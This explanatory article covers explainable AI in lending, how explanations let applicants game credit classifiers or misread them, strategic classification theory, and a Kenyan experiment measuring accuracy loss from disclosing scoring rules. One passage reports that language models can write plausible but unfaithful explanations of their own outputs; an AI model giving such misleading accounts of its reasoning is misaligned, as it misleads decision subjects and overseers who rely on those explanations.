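# When explaining an AI model enables gaming or false understanding

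## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and who receives it?

An automated decision is one that an institution reaches by running data about a case through a computer model, whether or not a person approves the result. Banks decide on loans this way, card companies block payments, and some courts consult a model's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but the path between them is too complex to follow. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that tries to give people a usable account of that path. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the concern back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that had its own explanation component. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the field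 took its present shape after a 2016 funding programme from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Explanations can also do harm. People who learn how a model decides may change the things it measures about them and so get a decision they should not get. Others may read a partial or mistaken explanation and trust an output, or their own understanding of the model, more than they should. Both risks depend on who learns what, which varies widely even for a single loan decision.

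### One loan decision

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, here "approve" or "deny". It uses features, which are measured properties of the case, such as income or the number of late payments. Most classifiers of this kind combine the features into a score and compare it with a fixed cut-off, called a threshold, to decide the category. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call such a model a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*.

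An invented applicant has four weak points: late payments, several recent credit inquiries (other lenders checking her file), a short credit history, and high utilisation (using most of her card limit). The model predicts the probability *p* that she will default, and its score is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), so a higher score is worse. A reference applicant with a clean record scores −8. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Short history and high utilisation add 4, but only when they occur together. Her score is therefore −8 + 3 + 2.5 + 4 = 1.5. The lender denies anyone whose predicted default probability exceeds 10 per cent, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. The weights come from a worked example by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*; the starting score and the threshold are made up.

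| Her application | Score | Predicted default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 1.5 | 82% | Deny |
| Without the inquiries | −1.0 | 27% | Deny |
| Without the late payments | −1.5 | 18% | Deny |
| With low utilisation | −2.5 | 8% | Approve |
| Without late payments or inquiries | −4.0 | 2% | Approve |

### The forms an explanation takes

The fullest explanation is the rule itself, with every feature, weight and cut-off. With it, the applicant could reproduce the table and find every route to approval, including routes that leave her no likelier to repay. She would still not know whether any of the features cause people to default. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, and the rule explains only the system's denial. Her rule is also short, whereas a modern model may contain millions of interconnected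 variables, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A lay reader would learn very little from a full list of them.

Lenders more often give a short list of main reasons. As of 2026, US law requires them to give specific reasons after a refusal, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that in practice they list no more than four. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant therefore learns which parts of her record counted against her, but not how heavily, or what level would have been enough. The reasons listed also depend on a comparison that she never sees. Official guidance on the US rule suggests comparing an applicant with people who scored at or just above the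 pass mark, or with all applicants. In the credit records that *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) analyses, revolving credit (card-type borrowing) became the largest contribution to a declined score when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar histories of late payment.

A feature attribution quantifies how much each feature contributed to a model's output. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one such method for refusal notices, which Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail. It starts from an approved reference profile, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order. Late payments get 3 and inquiries get 2.5 in any order. Short history and high utilisation carry a joint penalty of 4, which the method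 assigns to whichever it switches later, so each averages 2. The contributions add up to 9.5, the full difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

This attribution correctly divides up the model's output, but it can still mislead the applicant about what to change. A notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and credit inquiries. If she fixes either one, the lender will refuse her again, although low credit utilisation alone would have got her the loan. If the utilisation entry were a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Attributions divide up a past output without predicting what a change would do, and some misdescribe even that output.

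A counterfactual explanation states a change in the features that would have altered the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant here would learn that she would have qualified with low utilisation and everything else the same. This explanation is precise and usable, but it also reveals a point on the lender's decision boundary, which Martens and colleagues count as a leak of proprietary information.

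The explanation leaves out a lot, though. She does not learn about her late payments, the largest single item in the attribution, or that a longer credit history would have worked just as well. She also does not learn that the approval would be narrow, at −2.5 against a cut-off of −2.2, so another adverse entry could undo it. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who follows advice to raise her income by changing jobs and thereby shortens her length of employment, a feature nobody had mentioned to her. They also warn that an explanation built around the easiest change can hide that a decision depended largely on something the person cannot change, such as race. And a counterfactual gives people a target without the steps to reach it, a point that *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) takes from earlier work.

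A lender could instead show her similar past cases and what the model decided in each, but she would have to guess which similarities mattered. Examples drawn from the training data can also expose sensitive details about the people in them.

Finally, a language model can write the explanation as free text. If it only puts computed figures into words, the text can be about as good as the figures. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, built such a system, in which a language model interprets the applicant's question and picks a method while separate code computes the values. If the language model composes the reasons itself, nothing guarantees that the text reflects the computation. The applicant might read a paragraph about unstable employment, which is not among the decision model's features. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers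 train and evaluate language models favours convincing explanations of their own outputs over accurate ones.

### Who receives an explanation, and what for

Researchers disagree about whom explanations are for. Afroogh and colleagues describe a single field in which some projects aim to win end users' trust, others to help developers debug, and others to satisfy regulators. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) uses legal requirements to identify four audiences, which is a workable division.

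The decision subject is the person the model makes a decision about, such as the loan applicant. Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help this person understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change for next time. As the loan example showed, these aims can require different information. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what the lender held against her, but to qualify next time she needs to know the easiest change that would get her approved.

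An advised user, such as a loan officer, judge or doctor, receives the model's output as advice and makes the final decision. This user mainly wants to know whether to accept the output in a given case. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and later wants to see its reasoning about a particular patient when treating them.

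Auditors, including regulators and courts, usually check after decisions have been made whether the system works properly and lawfully. Developers want to find faults, such as a model that relies on a feature with no real connection to the outcome. Developers have used explanation methods the most so far. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews with organisations and found that the readers of explanations of individual outputs were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. The attribution that a refused applicant receives may therefore come from a tool designed for engineers.

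Anyone who argues for withholding explanations has to consider what these people would lose. Without an explanation, the applicant cannot discover that she was refused the loan because of a single wrong entry. Bias is also harder to find. According to the legislative history that Shanklin and colleagues review, the US notice duty rests on the theory that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Barocas and colleagues show from the same history that Congress also wanted refused applicants to learn where their credit falls short so that they could improve it.

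### Gaming and false understanding

Suppose the applicant receives the counterfactual about utilisation. She can pay down her cards, after which she owes less and is presumably a safer borrower. This is improvement: the feature changes because the underlying quality has changed. Or she can ask the card company for a higher limit. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so it falls although she owes exactly as much as before. This is gaming, which means changing a feature to obtain a better decision without changing the quality that the feature stands for. (A lender who cares about spare borrowing capacity might disagree and call the higher limit an improvement, so the line depends on what the lender was trying to measure.)

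Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of a wider gap between features and actions. A lender names a feature expecting the applicant to change it in one way, but the applicant can change it in others. Martens and colleagues give a criminal example, in which a card company explains that it flagged a payment for its round amount and fraudsters stop using round amounts. In both cases the recipient acts on a true explanation, and a false one would be of little help to a fraudster.

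False understanding is the belief that one can predict or account for a model's behaviour when one cannot. A false explanation can cause it, but so can a true and incomplete one. Xuan and colleagues tested this in an online study of 316 people about raising a credit card limit. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation shown, and participants could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Among participants who had only the explanation and a brief note on what it conveyed, those given a feature attribution recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Those given a curve showing how the score moves as one feature varies recognised 16.4 per cent. The attribution group answered 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, so people mostly went wrong by inferring things the explanation did not show. In interviews before the study, seven of nine participants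 took the features in a counterfactual to be the most important ones for the original decision. A loan applicant who reasons this way will conclude that her late payments hardly mattered if the counterfactual leaves them out.

Gaming requires someone who can change the features and benefits from the result, usually the decision subject. The decision-maker (the institution that sets and applies the classifier) bears much of the harm. But false understanding can affect any recipient, and it may lead an auditor to approve a discriminatory model or a developer to fix the wrong fault. The applicant who raises her card limit and dismisses her late payments has both gamed the model and misunderstood it.

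False understanding is a belief. It differs from over-reliance, which is the act of accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A loan officer who accepts every output without reading the explanation over-relies on the model but doesn't believe they understand it. False understanding can also lead people to reject useful outputs, which a study that counts only wrongly accepted outputs would miss. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who is convinced that income is the only ground for refusal, finds the attributions baffling, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

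Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paragraph about unstable employment is plausible because lenders do care about jobs, but unfaithful because the model never used that feature. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. A reader can judge plausibility unaided but needs access to the model to judge faithfulness, and even then *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

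Shanklin and colleagues argue that explanations are often ambiguous, which is part of the difficulty. The notice that names late payments and inquiries could mean that the refusal depended on them, which is true because removing both lowers the score to −4 and the lender approves. It could also mean that these two marks were enough for a refusal, but an applicant with only those marks against her scores −2.5 and gets the loan.

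## How does knowing a classifier help people change its decision?

A loan applicant can lower her credit utilisation by asking her card company for a higher limit. This takes some time and perhaps a fee, but it improves her chance of getting the loan. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects make trades like this. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* described spam filtering as a Stackelberg competition, a model from economics in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. The email provider chooses a filter, and spammers write their next messages with that filter in mind. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), applied the same structure to decisions about people, and much later work builds on their version.

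### The game

The decision-maker first publishes a rule. A decision subject who would fail under the rule looks for the easiest change to her features that would let her pass. She makes the change if a good decision is worth more to her than the effort; otherwise she changes nothing. The decision-maker then applies the rule to whatever features she presents. Because it knows how much effort each change takes, it can predict how people will respond to any rule, and it picks the rule that will be most accurate after they respond.

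Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the rule approves someone with features *x* and 0 if it refuses her. Let *v* be the value of approval to her and *c*(*x*, *x′*) the cost of moving from *x* to *x′*. She moves to the *x′* that maximises *v·f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*). The decision-maker chooses *f* to maximise the share of people for whom *f*(*x′*) matches the decision they deserved based on their original features *x*. Hardt and colleagues treat every change as gaming, because nobody in their model can become deserving of approval by changing.

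In this game, subjects know the rule exactly, which *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes as a key assumption throughout the literature. The decision-maker knows what every change costs. Brückner and Scheffer assumed the same of their email provider, according to the summary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020).

### A worked example

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 10, and approval is worth 3 to each applicant. One feature adds 2 points per unit and costs 1 per unit to change. An applicant's true score is her score before she changes anything, and she deserves the loan if her true score is at least 10.

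Once the lender publishes this rule, an applicant will pay up to 3 to pass. That buys 3 units, or 6 points, so anyone with a true score of 4 or more can get the loan. (Someone at exactly 4 only breaks even, but we assume she goes ahead.) The lender now mistakenly approves everyone with a true score between 4 and 10.

It also loses information. Applicants with true scores from 4 to 10 all present a score of exactly 10, because they have no reason to go higher, and the lender can no longer tell them apart. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a goal. Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who knew that a school counted them could buy many that nobody reads.

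The lender can correct its decisions by raising the threshold to 16, even though the scores remain distorted. Applicants will still pay to add at most 6 points, so only those with a true score of at least 10 will reach the threshold. Everyone with a true score from 10 to 16 now presents exactly 16, so the lender still cannot rank them, but it approves the right people. The published rule therefore remains useful, despite what Goodhart's law might suggest, provided the lender knows what approval is worth to applicants and what it costs them to change their scores.

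With many features, finding the best rule can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference. For these costs, one of the lender's best rules is to approve everyone whose features cost at least a certain amount to reach. In the simplest case, a feature's weight is set by its cost per unit, so a school would give very little weight to books, which are cheap, however well they predict success. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats the game as a special case of prediction that alters what it predicts, still describes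 the general problem as intractable.

A lender's estimate of costs will also be somewhat wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that only roughly reflected a spammer's lost revenue. They report that it beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were quite inaccurate and spammers gamed only a little. But they simulated the gaming from a cost function, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the costs but is weaker evidence of how people respond to a published rule.

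### The burden on honest applicants

An applicant with a true score of 12 deserves the loan and would have got it under the old threshold without doing anything. With the threshold at 16, she needs 4 more points, which takes 2 units at a cost of 2, so her net gain from the loan is only 1. For an applicant with a true score of exactly 10, the cost is 3, which is the full value of the loan to her.

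In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average of these costs, each being the least a deserving person must incur for the rule to approve them. If the deserving applicants had true scores of 10, 12 and 16, the burden would be about 1.7 at the higher threshold and zero at the original one. The paper proves that for a broad class of costs, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary rule also imposes a higher burden.

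The proof first reduces every rule to a threshold on the probability that an applicant deserves approval. This works because applicants who need to change will move only as far as the easiest point that passes. Raising the threshold from its ordinary level improves accuracy up to a peak and then lowers it, while the burden on applicants never falls. The lender's best rule in the game is the threshold at this peak, so it imposes the highest burden of any threshold between the ordinary level and the peak.

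Milli and colleagues therefore recommend considering thresholds between the ordinary one and the most robust one. In their example, an aid organisation allocating scarce supplies after a disaster would waste some on people who game the rule if it used the ordinary threshold, and would make victims go to great expense to prove their need if it used the most robust one. They also note that people learn to game a rule gradually, as self-published romance authors did when they swapped tips about Amazon's recommendation system in private chat groups. So a lender could raise the threshold over time instead of going straight to 16, which would burden honest applicants to prevent gaming that may not have started yet.

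The theorem depends on Milli and colleagues' assumption that a change costs an applicant something only if it moves them to features that signal a higher chance of deserving approval. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) points out that people can't always trade one feature for another this freely. For example, a student can't raise their score on the SAT, the US college admissions test, just by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities. The paper's model allows some features to be harder to change than others.

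### When some people can change more cheaply

Now suppose some applicants pay only 0.5 per unit, perhaps because they have savings or a good adviser. Spending 3 gets them 6 units, or 12 points, so at a threshold of 16 they can again pass with a true score of 4.

| Threshold | Lowest true score that passes, at 1 per unit | Lowest true score that passes, at 0.5 per unit | Cost of passing with a true score of 12, at 1 per unit | Cost of passing with a true score of 12, at 0.5 per unit |
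|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 19 | 13 | 7 | 3.5 (not worth it) | 1.75 |
| 22 | 16 | 10 | 5 (not worth it) | 2.5 |

No single threshold is right for both groups. At 16, the lender decides correctly about people with higher costs but approves undeserving people with lower costs. At 22, it decides correctly about people with lower costs but refuses deserving people with higher costs. At any threshold in between, it makes both mistakes.

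Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. When one group has higher costs than the other, a lender that chooses its rule sensibly will wrongly approve only people from the low-cost group and wrongly refuse only people from the high-cost group. They assume the lender must use one rule for everyone, because decision-makers can rarely set different rules for different groups, especially where the law protects the characteristic that defines the groups.

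The lender still has to choose between the two mistakes. If the groups are equally large, true scores are evenly spread, and both mistakes cost the lender the same, then every threshold from 16 to 22 in the example produces the same number of errors, so accuracy gives the lender no reason to favor either group. Hu and colleagues show that this tie depends on each unit costing the same as the last. If each further unit costs more, the most accurate threshold is the strictest in that range, and all the errors are refusals of deserving people in the high-cost group. If each further unit costs less, the most accurate threshold is the most lenient in that range, and all the errors are undeserved approvals in the low-cost group.

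Subsidising the high-cost group can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the lender has settled on a cutoff of 16 and offers to pay half of that group's costs. Everyone now pays 0.5 per unit, so the lender can raise the cutoff to 22 and decide correctly about everyone. The subsidised applicant with a true score of 12 used to pay 2 for her loan and now pays 2.5. No applicant in either group is better off, and most of those who can get a loan pay more for it. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can benefit only the decision-maker. In many such cases, everyone, including the decision-maker, would have preferred that nobody could change their features.

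Groups can face unequal burdens even when the same change is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A black applicant who would repay a loan therefore tends to start further below any given threshold. When they assumed that every point was equally hard to gain, the gap between the two groups' burdens grew as the threshold rose, and it grew faster when points were harder to gain. The score distributions are real, but the data don't show anyone changing a score, so the size of the gap depends on the assumed difficulty.

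### Gaming and improvement

So far the true score has been fixed. Suppose instead that the feature is debt repaid, and that each unit of repayment makes the applicant a safer borrower. With the same numbers as before, someone who starts at 4 and gains 6 points by repaying debt has a true score of 10 when the lender decides. She now deserves the loan, but a lender that has raised its threshold to 16 will refuse her. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) makes a similar criticism of earlier work, arguing that rules designed without distinguishing real improvement from gaming can be too conservative.

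Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which rules lead people to make real effort. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, look up the homework answers online, or study, which helps with both. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each piece of work, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to one piece. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating on it raises the grade more than an hour of studying, so the student cheats. If each counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds only 1.5, so the student studies, even though cheating is still the fastest way to raise either mark alone.

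This doesn't always work. If cheating added 5 points instead of 3, even equal weights would give 2.5 points for cheating and 2 for studying, and any other weights would make one kind of cheating even more rewarding. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general test is whether people could replace the desired effort with a smaller amount of other effort and do at least as well on every feature. A rule that rewards higher feature values can get people to make the desired effort only if they couldn't, and in that case a weighted sum of the features is enough. A lender worried about people raising their card limits could apply the same idea by scoring the balance owed as well as utilisation, because repaying debt improves both and a higher limit improves only utilisation.

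Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows which actions it wants and how much each one changes each feature. Miller and colleagues argue that this is already knowledge of cause and effect, and that nobody can reliably encourage improvement without it. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who find out will contribute more. This will make them more skilled if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if skilled engineers simply tend to contribute more. Past data can show the same correlation between skill and contributions in either case.

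They define the improvement a rule produces as the average change in the real outcome, such as engineering skill, after everyone has responded to the rule. They classify a rule as encouraging improvement if this change is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because the change is an average, a rule that encourages improvement may still lead some individuals to game it.

A decision-maker can sometimes prevent gaming without limiting a rule to features that cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on a symptom can still produce improvement if people find it easier to change the symptom together with its cause than to change the symptom alone. For example, low utilisation might be only a sign of a careful borrower, but if most people find that repaying debt is the easiest way to lower it, rewarding low utilisation will still lead them to repay. The effect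 of a rule therefore depends on how hard each change is for people as well as on what causes what.

Their main theorem concerns a hypothetical method that takes data and how hard each feature is to change, and always either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Given two related features, one could specify that only the first is easy to change and ask the method for a rule that improves the second. If it finds one, the first feature causes the second, and if it reports that none exists, the second causes the first. Repeating this for each pair of directly linked features would reveal the direction of every link, which observational data generally cannot do. So the method would have to contain causal knowledge already, or get it from something like an experiment.

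The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Miller and colleagues show that this is true for a large class of models but not for all. They also say the theorem doesn't prove impossibility, since people can learn about causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concludes that later work has to assume something about the causal structure. It describes researchers who learn that structure from how people respond as the decision-maker tries out rules, or from the effects of rules already published. The practical difficulty for a lender is that records of who repaid don't establish whether lowering utilisation makes anyone more likely to repay.

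The theory of social burden has the same difficulty. Miller and colleagues show that constructing the kind of costs Milli and colleagues assume also requires knowing which changes raise a person's real quality. To calculate a threshold's burden on its own applicants without assuming a cost, a lender would need much of the causal knowledge that it lacks when it tries to reward improvement.

Even a real improvement may not be the one the decision-maker wants. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. A patient can lower her cholesterol with a better diet or with statins, and both reduce her risk, so neither is gaming. Her doctor may still prefer the diet, because drugs can have side effects. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker label features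 as desirable or undesirable to change directly, and they account for diet's effect on cholesterol. Finding a rule that directs enough effort to the desirable features is tractable when there is one such feature, but generally hard when there are several.

The line between good and bad responses therefore depends on what the decision-maker prefers as well as what it is trying to measure. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling a response "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the system operator's point of view.

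### What a partial explanation gives away

Most of these models assume that people know the whole rule. A refused loan applicant usually doesn't, but to respond as the models predict, she only has to find the set of passing features that is easiest for her to reach and decide whether the loan is worth the effort. A counterfactual explanation gives her one set of features that would pass. If that set is the easiest for her to reach, knowing the full rule wouldn't help her any further with this decision.

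The counterfactual a lender gives an applicant often won't be the easiest one for her to achieve. The lender has to choose one from many, and it may choose the one with the smallest numerical change. She would then need more information to find an easier one.

If the score is a simple weighted sum and the applicant knows the reference profile, she can use a single numerical feature attribution to work out the weight of every feature on which she differs from that profile. If features interact, as short history and high utilisation did in the earlier loan example, the weights she works out for them will be wrong. A list of main reasons, which gives no amounts, reveals less than either kind of explanation.

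Explanations reveal more when someone can combine them. A counterfactual that puts an applicant exactly at the threshold for approval gives one point on the decision boundary. If the model is a weighted sum of two features, the boundary is a straight line, so two different points determine it. With twenty features, twenty suitably varied points would be enough. A model with interactions has a more complicated boundary, so the same number of points gives only an approximation, probably best near the cases explained. A broker who sees explanations for hundreds of refusals might therefore reconstruct much of a model that an applicant with one refusal would learn little about.

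People can also learn about a classifier without explanations. Hardt and colleagues say that outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point when they argue that secrecy is not a robust defence. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* models people who must estimate a hidden classifier from examples, which needs separate analysis.

What people can infer about a classifier depends on whom they know. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) models people who see the features and scores of others in their own group and fit a simple linear rule to them. If nobody in an applicant's group has ever had a mortgage, she can't learn from their scores how much a good mortgage record counts, and in the model she acts as if it counted for nothing. Publishing the rule would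 remove that disadvantage, but not differences in money or time.

The researchers also ask how much accuracy a decision-maker would lose by offering two groups similar incentives to make desirable changes. In experiments on standard datasets, the loss was greatest when the groups already differed on the features the decision-maker most wanted people to improve.

Partial information can also change which features people work on. Efthymiou and colleagues find in their heart-disease model that people who are uncertain about the rule put more effort into features they expect to matter and whose effect they are surer of. These may not be the features the decision-maker wants them to change. A refusal notice that states exactly how utilisation affects the score but mentions repayment history only vaguely could lead an applicant to focus on utilisation, even if she expects both to matter equally.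 Some researchers try to use this influence by choosing counterfactual explanations that encourage improvement.

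## How much accuracy is lost when a decision rule is disclosed?

The harm gaming does to a published rule depends on how far people change their features and whether they all change them by the same amount. Theory cannot determine either, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured both among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020 (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). They knew of no earlier work that had deployed a rule trained to anticipate gaming and tested it on people trying to game it.

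They modelled the experiment on digital credit, small loans that a lender approves by scoring how applicants use their phones. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time, and gaming was already a known problem. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study which phone habits a lender approved, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they paid people cash according to what a rule inferred about them.

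### The experiment

Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week the app offered them a "challenge". In control weeks they received a flat payment and had no reason to change anything. In other weeks the app paid them for one specific behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text they sent in the evening. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.)

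In the final weeks, the researchers tested complete rules. A participant might learn that she could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that she was a high earner. There were eight targets, including income, marital status and above-median intelligence on a standard test. For each target, the researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, trained to anticipate how people will respond to it. They also randomised whether people could see the rule. Under a secret rule, participants knew only the target and the maximum payment. Under a disclosed rule, they read the full formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what any amount of calling or texting would earn. A refused loan applicant learns far less from a list of reasons or a counterfactual.

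Every rule was a weighted sum of at most three features, so payments changed smoothly, with no cutoff. For a yes-or-no target, the correct payment was 1,000 shillings to people with the characteristic and nothing to everyone else. For a quantity such as income, the correct payment rose with the amount, up to 1,000 shillings. The researchers scored each rule by its root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between actual and correct payments. An error of $4 means that payments were typically about $4 off, with large mistakes counting more heavily.

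### What each behaviour costs to change

The strategy-robust rule needs an estimate of how hard each feature is to change, so the researchers first paid people for single behaviours. They randomly varied the behaviour and the amount, and sometimes charged people for a behaviour instead. They then compared the same people across weeks to estimate how much each behaviour changed with the payment or charge.

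To turn these responses into costs, they assumed that each further unit of change is harder than the last. If *d* is the change and *c* the cost parameter for that behaviour, the total cost is ½*cd*². Someone who earns *β* for each unit keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which happens when *cd* = *β*. Her observed behaviour is then

*x\** = *x* + *β*/*c*,

where *x* is her natural behaviour, meaning what she would do with no incentive. A larger weight in the rule moves her further, and a larger cost moves her less.

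| Behaviour in a week | Estimated *c* | Predicted change if each unit pays 1 shilling |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text her | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Day-to-day spread of evening texts (standard deviation) | 92.4 | 0.01 |

Texts are cheap to send, and a participant can get more of them by asking friends. Calls cost more, and incoming calls depend on other people. To change how much her evening texts vary from day to day, she would have to plan a complex pattern. Some estimates of how hard a behaviour is to change are too large to take literally, such as the figure of over 3 million for average call length. The estimation method deliberately pushes estimates upwards where the data show little response, so a figure like that is best read as meaning that nobody detectably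 changed their average call length within a week.

Changing one behaviour can change another. When the researchers paid people for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But only about 5 per cent of these cross-effects were statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers set them all to zero when they designed the rules.

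### How the strategy-robust rule uses these costs

A standard rule picks the weights that best predict the target from natural behaviour. The strategy-robust rule picks the weights that will predict it best after people have responded. With one feature, it chooses the constant *α* and weight *β* that minimise the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*)]²,

where *y* is the correct payment. The weight appears twice because it both scores the behaviour and changes it. The researchers added a penalty to both kinds of rule to keep them down to three features. For income, they arrived at these weights:

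| Shillings per unit | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | none |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | none | −0.121 |

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The response formula predicts that a typical participant who sees the standard rule will send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week and make about one more call. Under the strategy-robust rule, it predicts she will send only about three fewer texts a week, plus about two fewer in the evening. The weight on calls hardly changes between the two rules, because calls are harder to alter.

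If everybody sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the decision-maker could correct the payments by adjusting the rule's constant. The remaining errors come from differences between people. Participants who rated their technical skills as advanced found behaviours about 9 per cent easier to change. When differences the researchers could not explain are included, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences matter most for behaviours that are easy to change, because everyone's response is larger, so the strategy-robust rule tends to put less weight on those behaviours.

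Gaming can help a decision-maker identify the people it is looking for if those people find gaming easier than others do. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) simulates this case. A standard rule's squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people gamed it. A strategy-robust rule reduced the error to 10.4 with almost the same weights but a lower constant, which offset the general rise in scores. When the people being sought found gaming harder, the standard rule's error rose to 80. Disclosure can therefore improve accuracy in principle, but a lender shouldn't expect this if the people who try hardest to game its rule don't intend to repay.

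A decision-maker could instead retrain a standard rule whenever behaviour changes. In another simulation, with settings chosen to make gaming severe, Björkegren and colleagues found that the retrained rule never stabilised. The standard rule relied on a feature that people could easily change, and when they did, squared error rose from 0.25 in training to about 4,200 in use. Retraining shifted the weight to other features, people responded again, and the next retraining produced a rule close to the original. The strategy-robust rule had a squared error of about 7. Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest round, eventually did nearly as well, but only after several rounds of bad decisions.

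### The measured loss

Averaged over all eight targets, the errors in the Kenyan experiment were as follows.

| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points), and the data are compatible with an increase of roughly 11 to 34 per cent. If a decision-maker disclosed the rule and switched to the strategy-robust version at the same time, error would rise by 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2 points), and the data are compatible with an increase of roughly 1 to 18 per cent.

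Both percentages use the secret standard rule as their baseline. This is the right comparison for a lender that now uses an ordinary secret model and is considering publishing one, and by this measure the strategy-robust rule removes 59 per cent of the loss from disclosure. Disclosing a strategy-robust rule that was previously secret leads to a loss of about 11 per cent (from $3.71 to $4.13), not 9.3 per cent.

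The strategy-robust rule was 11 per cent more accurate than the standard one when both were disclosed, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.021). Its small advantage when both were secret could well be noise. The appendix, dated August 2026, gives the same error figures. The July 2023 version of an earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), reported losses of 17 and 6 per cent for the same experiment, so the estimates changed by several points as the researchers revised their analysis.

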